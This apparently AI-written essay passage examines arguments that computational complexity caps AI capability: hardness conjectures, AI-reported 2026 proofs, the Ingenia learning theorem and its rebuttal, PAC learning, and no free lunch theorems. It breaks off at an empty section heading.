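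### Small parameters and altered problems

Some problems are hard in general but easy when one feature of the input is small. Suppose an investigator has statements from 1,000 witnesses, many pairs of which contradict each other, and wants to know whether discarding 20 witnesses would remove every contradiction. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20 to try. But at least one witness in each contradicting pair has to go, so the investigator can pick one pair, try discarding each of the two witnesses, and in each case repeat with a contradiction that remains. After 20 rounds this gives at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and this limit would be the same with a million witnesses.

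Not every problem becomes easy in this way. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. To show that a task is infeasible, a critic therefore has to consider which features of its real cases are small and whether that makes the task easier.

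Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but its owners can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that it can always detect its location. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Branwen also recommends specialised algorithms, such as a sorting program that exploits the fact that most lists are already partly in order.

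These solutions improve performance by narrowing the task, so they are weak evidence of flexibility. The robot may fail in a warehouse without markings. A general agent could use the same strategy only if it could recognise which special method suited a new situation, or rearrange its surroundings by itself. People do both, so neither is impossible, but the success of a specialised system does not show that one machine can do either everywhere.

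### Returns to small advantages

Even if a machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, the practical difference might be great. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. The standard formula gives the program an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If we treat this as the probability of winning each game, the program wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Neither player plays perfectly, but the program makes fewer mistakes. Branwen also uses brains as an example. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as good at catching mice, so extra neurons appear to bring diminishing returns. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as cats, have transformed the planet.

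Success in chess, markets and wars depends on relative skill, but some other tasks have a fixed threshold. For example, a machine a million times as fast as its rivals can brute-force a cryptographic key only about 20 bits longer than they can, so a 256-bit key would still be out of reach for all of them. Premise 4 is therefore false for contests but can be true where success requires solving a problem of a particular size. So Branwen's objections defeat the general argument for a ceiling near the human level, but some tasks may still have one.

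### Hardness assumptions after the autumn of 2026

Branwen's list of ways around hardness results also includes the possibility that a conjecture behind one is false. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known conjectures about hardness, proving some and disproving others.

| Conjecture | What it states | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm | Open |
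| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | SAT with three letters per clause (3-SAT) needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0 | Refuted in October |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps | Refuted in October |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes essentially n³ steps | Refuted in October |
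| Unique Games | For certain constraint problems, even a poor approximation is NP-hard | Proved in October |
| VP ≠ VNP | An algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP | Proved in November |

The ETH matters most for arguments about AI, because it put a number on the cost of solving SAT. Fortnow explains its fall in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas with n variables and any fixed number of letters per clause. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes

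2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps,

where the O hides a constant multiplier. OpenAI also formalised the refutation in Lean, with a slightly weaker bound. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c.

Anthropic published its own refutation, also formalised in Lean, in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since written an 18-page elementary proof, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, with extensive help from ChatGPT.

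None of this speeds up practical solvers, because the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and set the hidden constant to 1, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.49 for 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Older algorithms solve 3-SAT in about 2^(0.39n) steps, so on these assumptions the new one would overtake them only beyond about 10¹⁶⁸ variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables.

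The refutation also doesn't apply to every problem in NP. Translating a travelling salesman problem into SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Critics can therefore still say that NP-hard problems are intractable if P ≠ NP, but they can no longer assume that SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. Results that theorists derived from this assumption no longer have a proof. One such result was that no algorithm for finding k mutual friends among n people could do much better than trying every group, which takes nᵏ steps. Fortnow points out that this may still be true even though the assumption is false.

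The other two refutations have even less practical effect. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which builds on a proof by an Anthropic model, reduces the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps before overheads. Both problems were already in P, so no argument that a task is infeasible depended on them.

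Many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm can prove little about whether one exists. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed the ETH and the hardness hypotheses for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. He had little evidence except that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. His belief that P ≠ NP also rested on the fact that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He found this more compelling than the failed attempts, but not a proof.

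VP ≠ VNP supports the hardness side. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that one calculates from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Polynomially many additions and multiplications are enough to compute the determinant of a large table. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least

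2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations,

where Ω, like O, hides a constant. This is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. If the constant were 1, the bound for a table with a million entries would be only about 3 million operations. The result also applies only to programs that add and multiply, and ordinary computers may be more powerful. Fortnow concludes that it provides no technique for proving P ≠ NP.

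In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the ETH was disproved, 95% afterwards, and 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Resolving P versus NP might matter less to AI than the problem's fame suggests. P could equal NP, but only through algorithms too slow to use. Fortnow writes in his December post that P ≠ NP could also coexist with SAT solvers and neural networks that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". So even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether real tasks include the hard cases.

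### Mathematical proof as a test

Mathematics is a good place to test the step from worst cases to practice, because its hardness results are unconditional and its successes are easy to recognise. Dean and Naibo's updated Lighthill–Rabin argument concerns the provability problem, which is to decide whether a given statement follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. It has four premises:

- Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
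- The complexity of the provability problem accurately measures how difficult finding proofs is.
- The provability problem has high complexity.
- If a problem has such high complexity, no hardware that people can build and use will solve arbitrary cases of it.

They conclude that AI will not make proofs substantially easier to find. Their premise about high complexity rests on the theorem that no algorithm can decide every case.

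In 2024 Dean and Naibo could point to AI's record in support. They examined three successes: a result in algebra from the 1990s, the colouring of whole numbers described above, and a 2024 improvement to a bound in combinatorics that took about 2.5 million rounds with a language model. They classed all three as refined brute force. All three problems also had a simple logical form, because finding one suitable object settled each of them. Famous open questions usually have a more complex form. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to the claim that every whole number has a certain checkable property, and no finite list of examples can confirm such a claim. Dean and Naibo expected AI's influence on mathematics to remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

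AI has since settled two of the problems Dean and Naibo named as typical high-profile open questions. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). Computational Complexity reports that the Lean version of the proof runs to 17 million lines. Dean and Naibo's paper opens with several optimistic predictions, including one from 1992 that automated reasoning programs would some day take on the Riemann hypothesis.

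The Navier–Stokes effort was a large search, but its agents must have been very selective about what they tried. NDTV reports that they used about 130 billion tokens of output. Exhaustive enumeration could have achieved almost nothing with that many tokens. Even if every token had been a complete candidate proof, a search through all strings of 50 symbols would have run out before it finished the strings of length seven. If any large, selective search counts as brute force, so does the work of generations of human mathematicians, and calling a method brute force no longer identifies a limit on what it can do.

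A result about colouring the plane is a clearer example of the same point. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are too few by constructing a network of 1,581 points. An OpenAI model later ruled out five colours by proving that any colouring with five could be turned into a better-behaved one, and then that no such well-behaved colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed when he heard of the result that the model had found a larger network. A known theorem guarantees that if five colours are too few, some finite network demonstrates it. The statement therefore has the simple logical form that Dean and Naibo associated with brute force, but the model proved it another way.

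The premise about measurement fails because the complexity of the whole provability problem does not measure the difficulty of the statements that mathematicians care about. The other three premises still hold. Dean and Naibo saw this danger themselves and asked whether naturally occurring questions might be easier than arbitrary ones, just as numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have long had an especially quick test for whether they are prime. Human mathematicians had partly answered this question long before 2026, because they had been finding proofs for centuries even though the same theorem applies to them.

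A defender of the argument can still say that finding proofs takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's model needed 14 million tokens to find its algorithm for 3-SAT, while the Navier–Stokes agents used more than 9,000 times as many. The two figures come from different companies and may not count the same things, but they suggest that difficulty varies enormously between problems. The classification of the provability problem does not predict any of that variation. P versus NP may be far harder, and Fortnow compares setting language models to work on it to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

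A better reason for caution about extending the lesson beyond mathematics is that a computer can check a finished proof in Lean, so a machine can try many ideas and discard those that fail. A doctor choosing a treatment or a government choosing a policy has no such checker and often gets only one attempt. Mathematics shows that even unconditional worst-case theorems can be a poor guide to performance, but it is weaker evidence of how well machines will do on tasks where they cannot tell whether they have succeeded.

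## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij and colleagues apply complexity theory to building an AI, whereas the hardness results so far concern problems that a machine would face once it existed. Their proof is about machine learning, in which engineers search for a program that reproduces examples of a behaviour instead of writing out that behaviour themselves. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem, after an imaginary engineer, and conclude that nobody will create human-like or human-level AI this way in the foreseeable future. The mathematics holds under a standard assumption, but it concerns a far wider problem than learning to behave like a person.

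### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia, a hypothetical engineer, wants a program that behaves like a human being. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues make the conditions ideal so that the remaining difficulty is a lower bound on what real engineers face.

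They also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm generates the behaviour in the examples. They allow that this algorithm may run in polynomial time. The program Dr. Ingenia wants therefore exists, and the only question is how long it takes to find it.

They call the formal version AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a source of examples D, the task is to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, for which

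Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as n binary digits |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours, each written as m binary digits |
| Bₛ | The behaviours that people might show in situation s |
| D | The probability distribution from which pairs of situations and behaviours come |
| A(s) | The behaviour that the algorithm produces in situation s |
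| ε(n) | The margin by which the algorithm must beat chance |
| δ(n) | The probability with which Dr. Ingenia's method must find such an algorithm |

The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. Suppose 256 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, so that random choice succeeds 25% of the time. If situations are 100 digits long and ε(n) is 1/n², the algorithm has to succeed only 25.01% of the time. The margin ε(n) may be 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n, but it may not shrink faster than all of them. The same rule applies to δ(n), so the method may fail on most attempts.

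### How a fast learner would solve a hard problem

The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Van Rooij and colleagues call their version Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string x of n binary digits with a label y, which is 0 or 1. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
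- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts it with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which case holds. The second case allows almost no advantage over tossing a coin. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the excess over 1/2 is at most about 10⁻³⁰, whereas a margin of 1/n² would be 10⁻⁸. The two cases can still be hard to tell apart, because labels that follow a short rule can look random to anybody who does not know the rule.

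Now suppose that somebody had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each label y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are only two behaviours, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run M many times on fresh examples and keep the programs it produces. If M succeeds on 1% of attempts, 500 runs leave less than a 1% risk that all of them fail.
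3. Test each program on new examples. With 40,000 tests, the typical sampling error is a quarter of a percentage point, which is small enough to detect an advantage of one point.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M must find a program that beats chance, and that program will pass the tests. If none exists, no program M produces within the size limit can pass. The whole procedure is fast if M is, so a fast M would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

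Because the procedure uses random samples, the contradiction requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is that randomised programs with a small chance of error cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Most theorists believe it. They also expect that deterministic programs can efficiently replace randomised ones, which would make the two assumptions equivalent.

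The assumption doesn't support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity will necessarily consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness implies only that no polynomial limits the resources needed, which could still grow far more slowly than an exponential. The theorem also gives no figure for any particular n, so claiming that everyday human situations are already too complex would require a separate estimate.

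### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem to argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a method that finds the object in a realistic time, and that the theorem rules out such a method. They do not say that AGI is impossible in principle. They want cognitive scientists to keep using computational ideas to formulate and test theories of the mind, but to give up what they call makeism, the view that people can build cognition in a computer and thereby explain it.

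They also predict that any AI system engineers build will fail to match human behaviour even approximately, because engineers have only feasible methods. If a system seems very human-like, they say, it has not been tested critically enough. They say the same of systems built for separate abilities, such as language or reasoning. Building these piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

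The argument that AGI is not inevitable hardly needs a theorem, because nobody has proved that machine learning will produce AGI. Guerzhoy, the main critic of van Rooij and colleagues' proof, agrees. Their predictions do depend on the theorem, but claim more than it establishes. Intractability is a worst-case property, so van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

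### One distribution or all of them

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy traces the proof's error to its use of the symbol D for two different distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour across situations. In the first step of the reduction, D becomes whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, provided that a computer can sample from it efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on that other distribution, and then the remaining steps would not work.

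The appendix to the original paper assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", and the proof is valid for such a method. But under that assumption, AI-by-Learning is the general problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, which theorists have known to be hard since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more structured, as Guerzhoy points out, and the proof does not use facts about this kind of structure. For example, natural images have regularities at several scales, and people's chess moves obey the rules of chess.

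His objection succeeds because a problem can be hard in general even when some of its cases are easy. SAT is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists for all formulas with two letters in every clause, such as (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Likewise, the hardness of learning in general doesn't prove that human behaviour is hard to learn.

Applying the formula to real conversation also shows the mismatch. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything would easily beat chance, because people might give that answer in a fair share of situations, whereas they would almost never say a random string of letters. The program would therefore solve AI-by-Learning for human conversation without learning anything. The hard cases have to be ones in which no stock response helps, such as labels that are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. If van Rooij and colleagues set a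 higher standard, the general problem would remain hard, but they would still have proved nothing about the human case.

The proof's low standard, slightly beating chance, is also a smaller concession than it looks. A theorem from around 1990, the basis of boosting, shows that a method that slightly beats chance on every distribution can be turned into one that is almost always right. Boosting retrains the method on the examples it got wrong and combines the resulting programs by a vote. If the size limit leaves room for the combined program, slight success on all distributions is about as hard as near-perfect success. On a single distribution, slight success can be much easier, as the stock answer shows.

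Guerzhoy supports his objection with a reductio. If one replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every step stays the same. The proof would therefore also show that no feasible method can learn to classify ImageNet. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012. Its first guess among 1,000 categories was right for more than half of the photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance.

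Guerzhoy's second example is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The learner only has to average the pixels and find the dividing line, which is easy for images of any size. If the proof applied to specific distributions, it would imply that this task is intractable too. This example also avoids an objection that a defender could raise to the first one, which is that the photographs have a limited size, while intractability concerns what happens as inputs grow without end.

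He also rejects the claim that the proof derives a lower bound. An idealized problem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one only if every change made to the real problem makes it easier. Error-free data makes it easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, so the idealized and real problems are not comparable.

The closest thing to a defence here is that D may not be completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and van Rooij herself imply that this restriction is significant. It excludes some distributions, such as those only an extremely slow program could generate. But a computer can produce ungrammatical nonsense or encrypted text just as efficiently, so the restriction does little to single out human behaviour.

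The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published the rebuttal in 2026, according to the references in Guerzhoy (2026), *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. In June of that year, van Rooij and Olivia Guest returned to the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They repeat that training AI to human-level cognition is intractable and say that the sun will die before machine learning creates AGI. They also extend the result to science, arguing that nobody can automate theory-making in cognitive science, but they do not answer the objection about D.

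### The role of the size limit

Another weakness of the theorem follows from a remark by Hirahara about his own result. In his construction, whenever a perfect program exists, it computes a parity rule, which labels a string 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd.

Parity rules are easy to learn from clean data. Take strings of three digits, and let a, b and c each be 1 if the rule uses that position and 0 if it does not. Suppose the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. In arithmetic where only odd and even matter, these give three equations:

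a + b = 1
b + c = 1
a + b + c = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c = 1, since 1 and −1 are both odd. The second equation then gives b = 0, and the first gives a = 1, so the rule uses the first and third positions. This method, called Gaussian elimination, takes polynomial time for strings of any length.

Deciding whether the rule has an unusually short description is NP-hard. An ordinary description takes one digit per position, so for strings of 1,000 digits it fills 125 bytes, plus a short routine for applying it. The problem becomes hard only when the size limit is tighter than that. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can always buy more memory, and modern neural networks have billions of adjustable numbers. In this example, about a hundred extra bytes would make every perfect rule in Hirahara's construction learnable.

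The Ingenia Theorem remains true as stated, because it allows any size limit, including very tight ones. But its proof does not show that learning is hard for an engineer with plenty of memory, even if D is arbitrary. Older results do show that learning is hard in this case, under a different assumption.

### Functions that are hard to learn

Leslie Valiant founded the modern theory of learning in 1984 with a definition now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. It must find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right on new examples. It must succeed for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples, so PAC learning, like AI-by-Learning, is a worst-case standard.

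Restricting the form of the answer can make learning hard. One example is learning diagnostic rules with three alternatives, such as "fever and rash, or cough and no fever, or headache and stiff neck". As Hirahara recounts, Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that this is NP-hard if the learner must state its answer in the same form. But every such rule can also be written as a list of conditions that must all hold, each joining three simple statements with "or". Learning is easy in this longer form, because the learner can start with every possible condition and cross out those that some positive example violates. With 100 symptoms, there are at most 200³, or 8 million, conditions.

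Some functions from cryptography are hard to learn whatever form the learner's answer takes. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt millions of random messages and label each encrypted text with the last digit of the original. The decryption program, with the private key built in, is short and fast and predicts these labels perfectly. If a learner could find any program that predicted them noticeably better than chance, the attacker could use that program to break the encryption.

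Michael Kearns and Valiant turned this idea into theorems in the late 1980s. They proved that if certain problems related to factoring large numbers are intractable, no efficient method can learn general logical formulas, finite automata or even some shallow neural networks. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Van Rooij and colleagues require a language that can express at least neural networks, logical circuits or finite automata, so the cryptographic theorems would have given them a similar conclusion without depending on a tight size limit.

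Assuming that secure codes exist is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP says that some cases of NP problems are hard, while a code is secure only if nearly all the cases it generates are hard. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents the unlearnability of general circuits as following from little more than P ≠ NP, but no such derivation is known. Hirahara describes the obstacle found by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao, who showed that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove this form of learning NP-hard unless another widely held conjecture is false.

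Engineers have known of these theorems throughout the rise of neural networks, yet networks still learned to recognise speech and photographs, because speech and photographs do not look like encrypted text. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the name Optiland for this situation, in which AI brings most of the practical benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbroken. The cryptographic theorems would apply to learning human behaviour if it resembled breaking codes, so a critic has to establish that resemblance.

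### Finding hard cases in human behaviour

Guerzhoy holds that nobody can repair the proof without a rigorous mathematical definition of the human distribution. That requirement is too strong. Someone repairing the proof would need only to identify a mathematical property of human behaviour and prove that anything with this property is hard to learn, much as physicists prove theorems about gases without tracking each molecule. But van Rooij and colleagues offer no such property beyond efficient sampling.

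An obvious way to repair the proof is to appeal to people's ability to carry out algorithms. Somebody could encrypt messages with pen and paper, so data about human behaviour might include the outputs of functions that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy raises several difficulties with this repair. People have limited working memory and need paper for long calculations, and if the data includes what they write down, the steps may be much easier to learn than the final answer. People may also carry out only algorithms that are already known or similar to known ones, in which case the training data may contain the program itself.

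His example of a one-time pad shows what goes wrong if the critic hides the steps. A one-time pad is a secret list of random digits that a sender combines with a message to encrypt it. Without the pad, no machine or other person can predict the encrypted text, so failing to predict it would not make a machine less human-like. By the standard in AI-by-Learning, a wrong guess of the right length would not even count as a failure, because a person with an unknown pad might write that string. If the situation includes the pad, the task is simple arithmetic.

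Guerzhoy's reply defeats the simplest version of the repair. It does not rule out a subtler version, in which some ordinary ability, such as understanding a joke, depends on a rule that is easy to use but very hard to infer from examples. He admits that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable, and neither side has a proof about the actual distribution.

The other barrier he describes is inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations to others. The no free lunch theorems imply that no learner is better than the rest on average over all possible problems, but learners can differ enormously on a particular problem. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits natural images. A suitable bias might similarly help a learner model human behaviour.

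The existing proof already covers learners with every possible inductive bias, and all of them fail on arbitrary distributions. Appealing to inductive biases therefore does not weaken the proof, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that they are not directly at issue there. They matter once a critic restricts the claim to human behaviour, because some bias may then fit that behaviour. Whether engineers can find such a bias is an open question.

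Guerzhoy uses human evolution to cast doubt on P ≠ NP as a premise for scepticism about language models. If P ≠ NP makes it intractable to produce organisms with human-level language, he argues, then the fact that evolution produced them means that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. But evolution may have solved an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. His own comparison with SAT allows for this, so the existence of people gives no reason to doubt P ≠ NP.

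### What a valid theorem would have to show

A theorem about one fixed pattern of human behaviour cannot work in the form that van Rooij and colleagues chose. They grant that some efficient algorithm A generates the behaviour. A "learner" that ignores all the examples and prints A would therefore run quickly and always succeed, provided that A fits within the size limit. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but in complexity theory it only has to exist. Learning a single computable target is therefore never intractable in the formal sense.

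To avoid this, a critic would have to define a family of targets, such as all the ways people might behave that are consistent with what engineers know before they collect data. The critic would then have to prove that no efficient learner succeeds across the family, and give evidence that actual human behaviour is not one of the members that are easy to learn. If the family consists of all efficiently computable rules, the proof is easy, but finding that evidence is hopeless. A narrower family would make the evidence more relevant but the proof harder.

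The standard of success must also rule out a program that always says "I don't know" without ruling out people. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues for a very high standard, on which general intelligence requires exact learning and not just good average performance on one distribution. The paper cites experiments in which researchers trained transformers, the networks behind large language models, to add or multiply long numbers. Despite simplifications and special adjustments, none generalised perfectly to longer numbers. Requiring exactness makes it easier to prove that learning is hard. But people also make mistakes in long multiplication, so a proof that no machine can learn it perfectly from examples would not show that human-level ability is out of reach.

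Access to information can matter as much as the standard. Finite automata are hard to learn from random examples if the cryptographic assumptions hold. But Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can learn them in polynomial time if it can also choose strings and see whether the automaton accepts them. Dr. Ingenia only draws samples, while real engineers can also ask people chosen questions, collect explanations along with answers, write parts of the system by hand, and let it learn from the results of its own actions. A theorem about AGI would have to allow for all of these methods or limit its conclusion to systems that learn from passive observation.

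It would also need to estimate how much computation learning requires. Cryptographers choose a key length by estimating how many operations the best known attack would take, and they revise the estimate when attacks improve. Nobody has a comparable estimate for learning to converse or to run a household. Without one, a proof that learning eventually takes too much computation as problems grow leaves open the possibility that it is feasible at human scale.

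Finally, the theorem would have to be consistent with the fact that children learn the language and customs of whatever community they grow up in, within a few years and from a limited number of examples. A theorem that covered every learning method and all the information available to a child would imply that children's learning is intractable too. The critic would therefore have to identify something that children have and engineers lack, most plausibly the biases that evolution built into the brain, and prove that engineers cannot discover or replace it with a feasible amount of computation.

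## Counting arguments that no system can be fully general

Counting arguments start from the number of possible tasks rather than the computation each one takes. They don't rely on any conjecture about P and NP, and they would apply even to an infinitely fast machine, because they depend only on how much a learner has seen or how much it can store.

### The no free lunch theorems

David Wolpert proved the best-known results of this kind in the 1990s. His 1996 theorem is about learning from examples. There is a finite set of cases, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of some cases and predicts the rest. If F is the set of all possible ways to label the cases, every learner L satisfies

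(1 / |F|) × Σ error(L, f) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over every f in F, and error(L, f) is the proportion of unseen cases that L gets wrong when f is the true labelling. On average, no learner beats tossing a coin.

Two true-or-false inputs, A and B, illustrate the argument. They have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions that output 0 or 1. Suppose a learner has seen that the output is 0 when both inputs are false. Eight functions fit this observation. The table compares a learner that now predicts 0 everywhere with one that predicts "A and B".

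| True function | Output if only B, only A, or both are true | Error of "always 0" | Error of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A and B | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A and not B | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B and not A | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A or B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

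*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) shows that, in a problem with eight equally likely situations, every learner is perfect in one, completely wrong in another, one-third wrong in three and two-thirds wrong in three. This is because, for any unseen case, half of the functions that fit what the learner has observed give 0 and half give 1. With three inputs there are 8 cases and 256 functions, and the average error is still 1/2. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with curves of different classifiers' performance across all possible problems. The area under every curve is the same, so a gain on some problems always means a loss on others.

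In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready extended the idea to search, where an algorithm tests cases one at a time to find one with a high value. For any two algorithms a and b that never test the same case twice, and any sequence v of m values,

Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all possible functions f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that moves towards higher values does no better, on average over all functions, than one that deliberately moves towards lower ones.

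Both theorems average over all functions equally. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains that the search theorem holds for a smaller collection of equally likely functions if and only if the collection is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the collection among the cases always produces another function in the collection. Very few collections meet this condition. For Boolean functions of two inputs, only 31 of the 65,535 possible collections do, and for three inputs only 511 of about 10⁷⁷. Igel and Toussaint consider practical problems unlikely to meet it. A map of a landscape, for example, has similar heights at neighbouring points, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern.

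Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that it does not follow that any particular algorithm works well in the real world. He also shows that an algorithm that does better under some probability distributions over functions must do worse under the others. A learner therefore needs assumptions that match the tasks it will meet. In the table above, suppose that making an input true can never change the output from 1 to 0. Five functions remain: always 0, A and B, A, B, and A or B. If they are equally likely, the learner that predicts "A and B" has an average error of 33%, against 53% for the one that predicts 0. But if the true function is one of the other three, the first learner's average error is 78%, against 44% for the second.

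### How many functions a system can represent

A simpler argument is that a system's memory limits how many functions it can represent. A Boolean function of n inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. A system with B bits of parameters has at most 2^B settings, and each setting computes one function. If B is smaller than 2ⁿ, the system cannot represent every such function, regardless of training.

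Take a system with 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes, and functions of 50 inputs. There are 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, and the share of functions that the system can represent is at most

2^(10¹³) / 2^(2⁵⁰) ≈ 2^(−1.116 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10^(−3.36 × 10¹⁴).

That is one function in a number with about 336 trillion digits.

Accepting approximate answers helps little. If the system stored the outputs for 10¹³ of the cases and guessed the rest, it would be right about 50.4% of the time. A cleverer encoding could do better, but for nearly all functions no setting of the parameters is right in more than 56% of cases.

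More memory would not help for long either. The same 10¹³ bits can hold a complete table of any function with up to 43 inputs. But a black-and-white picture 17 pixels square has 289 inputs, and a complete table for one way of sorting such pictures into two groups would take about 10⁸⁷ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system, living or artificial, can represent more than a tiny fraction of the possible ways to sort even these small pictures.

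### LeCun, Hassabis and human generality

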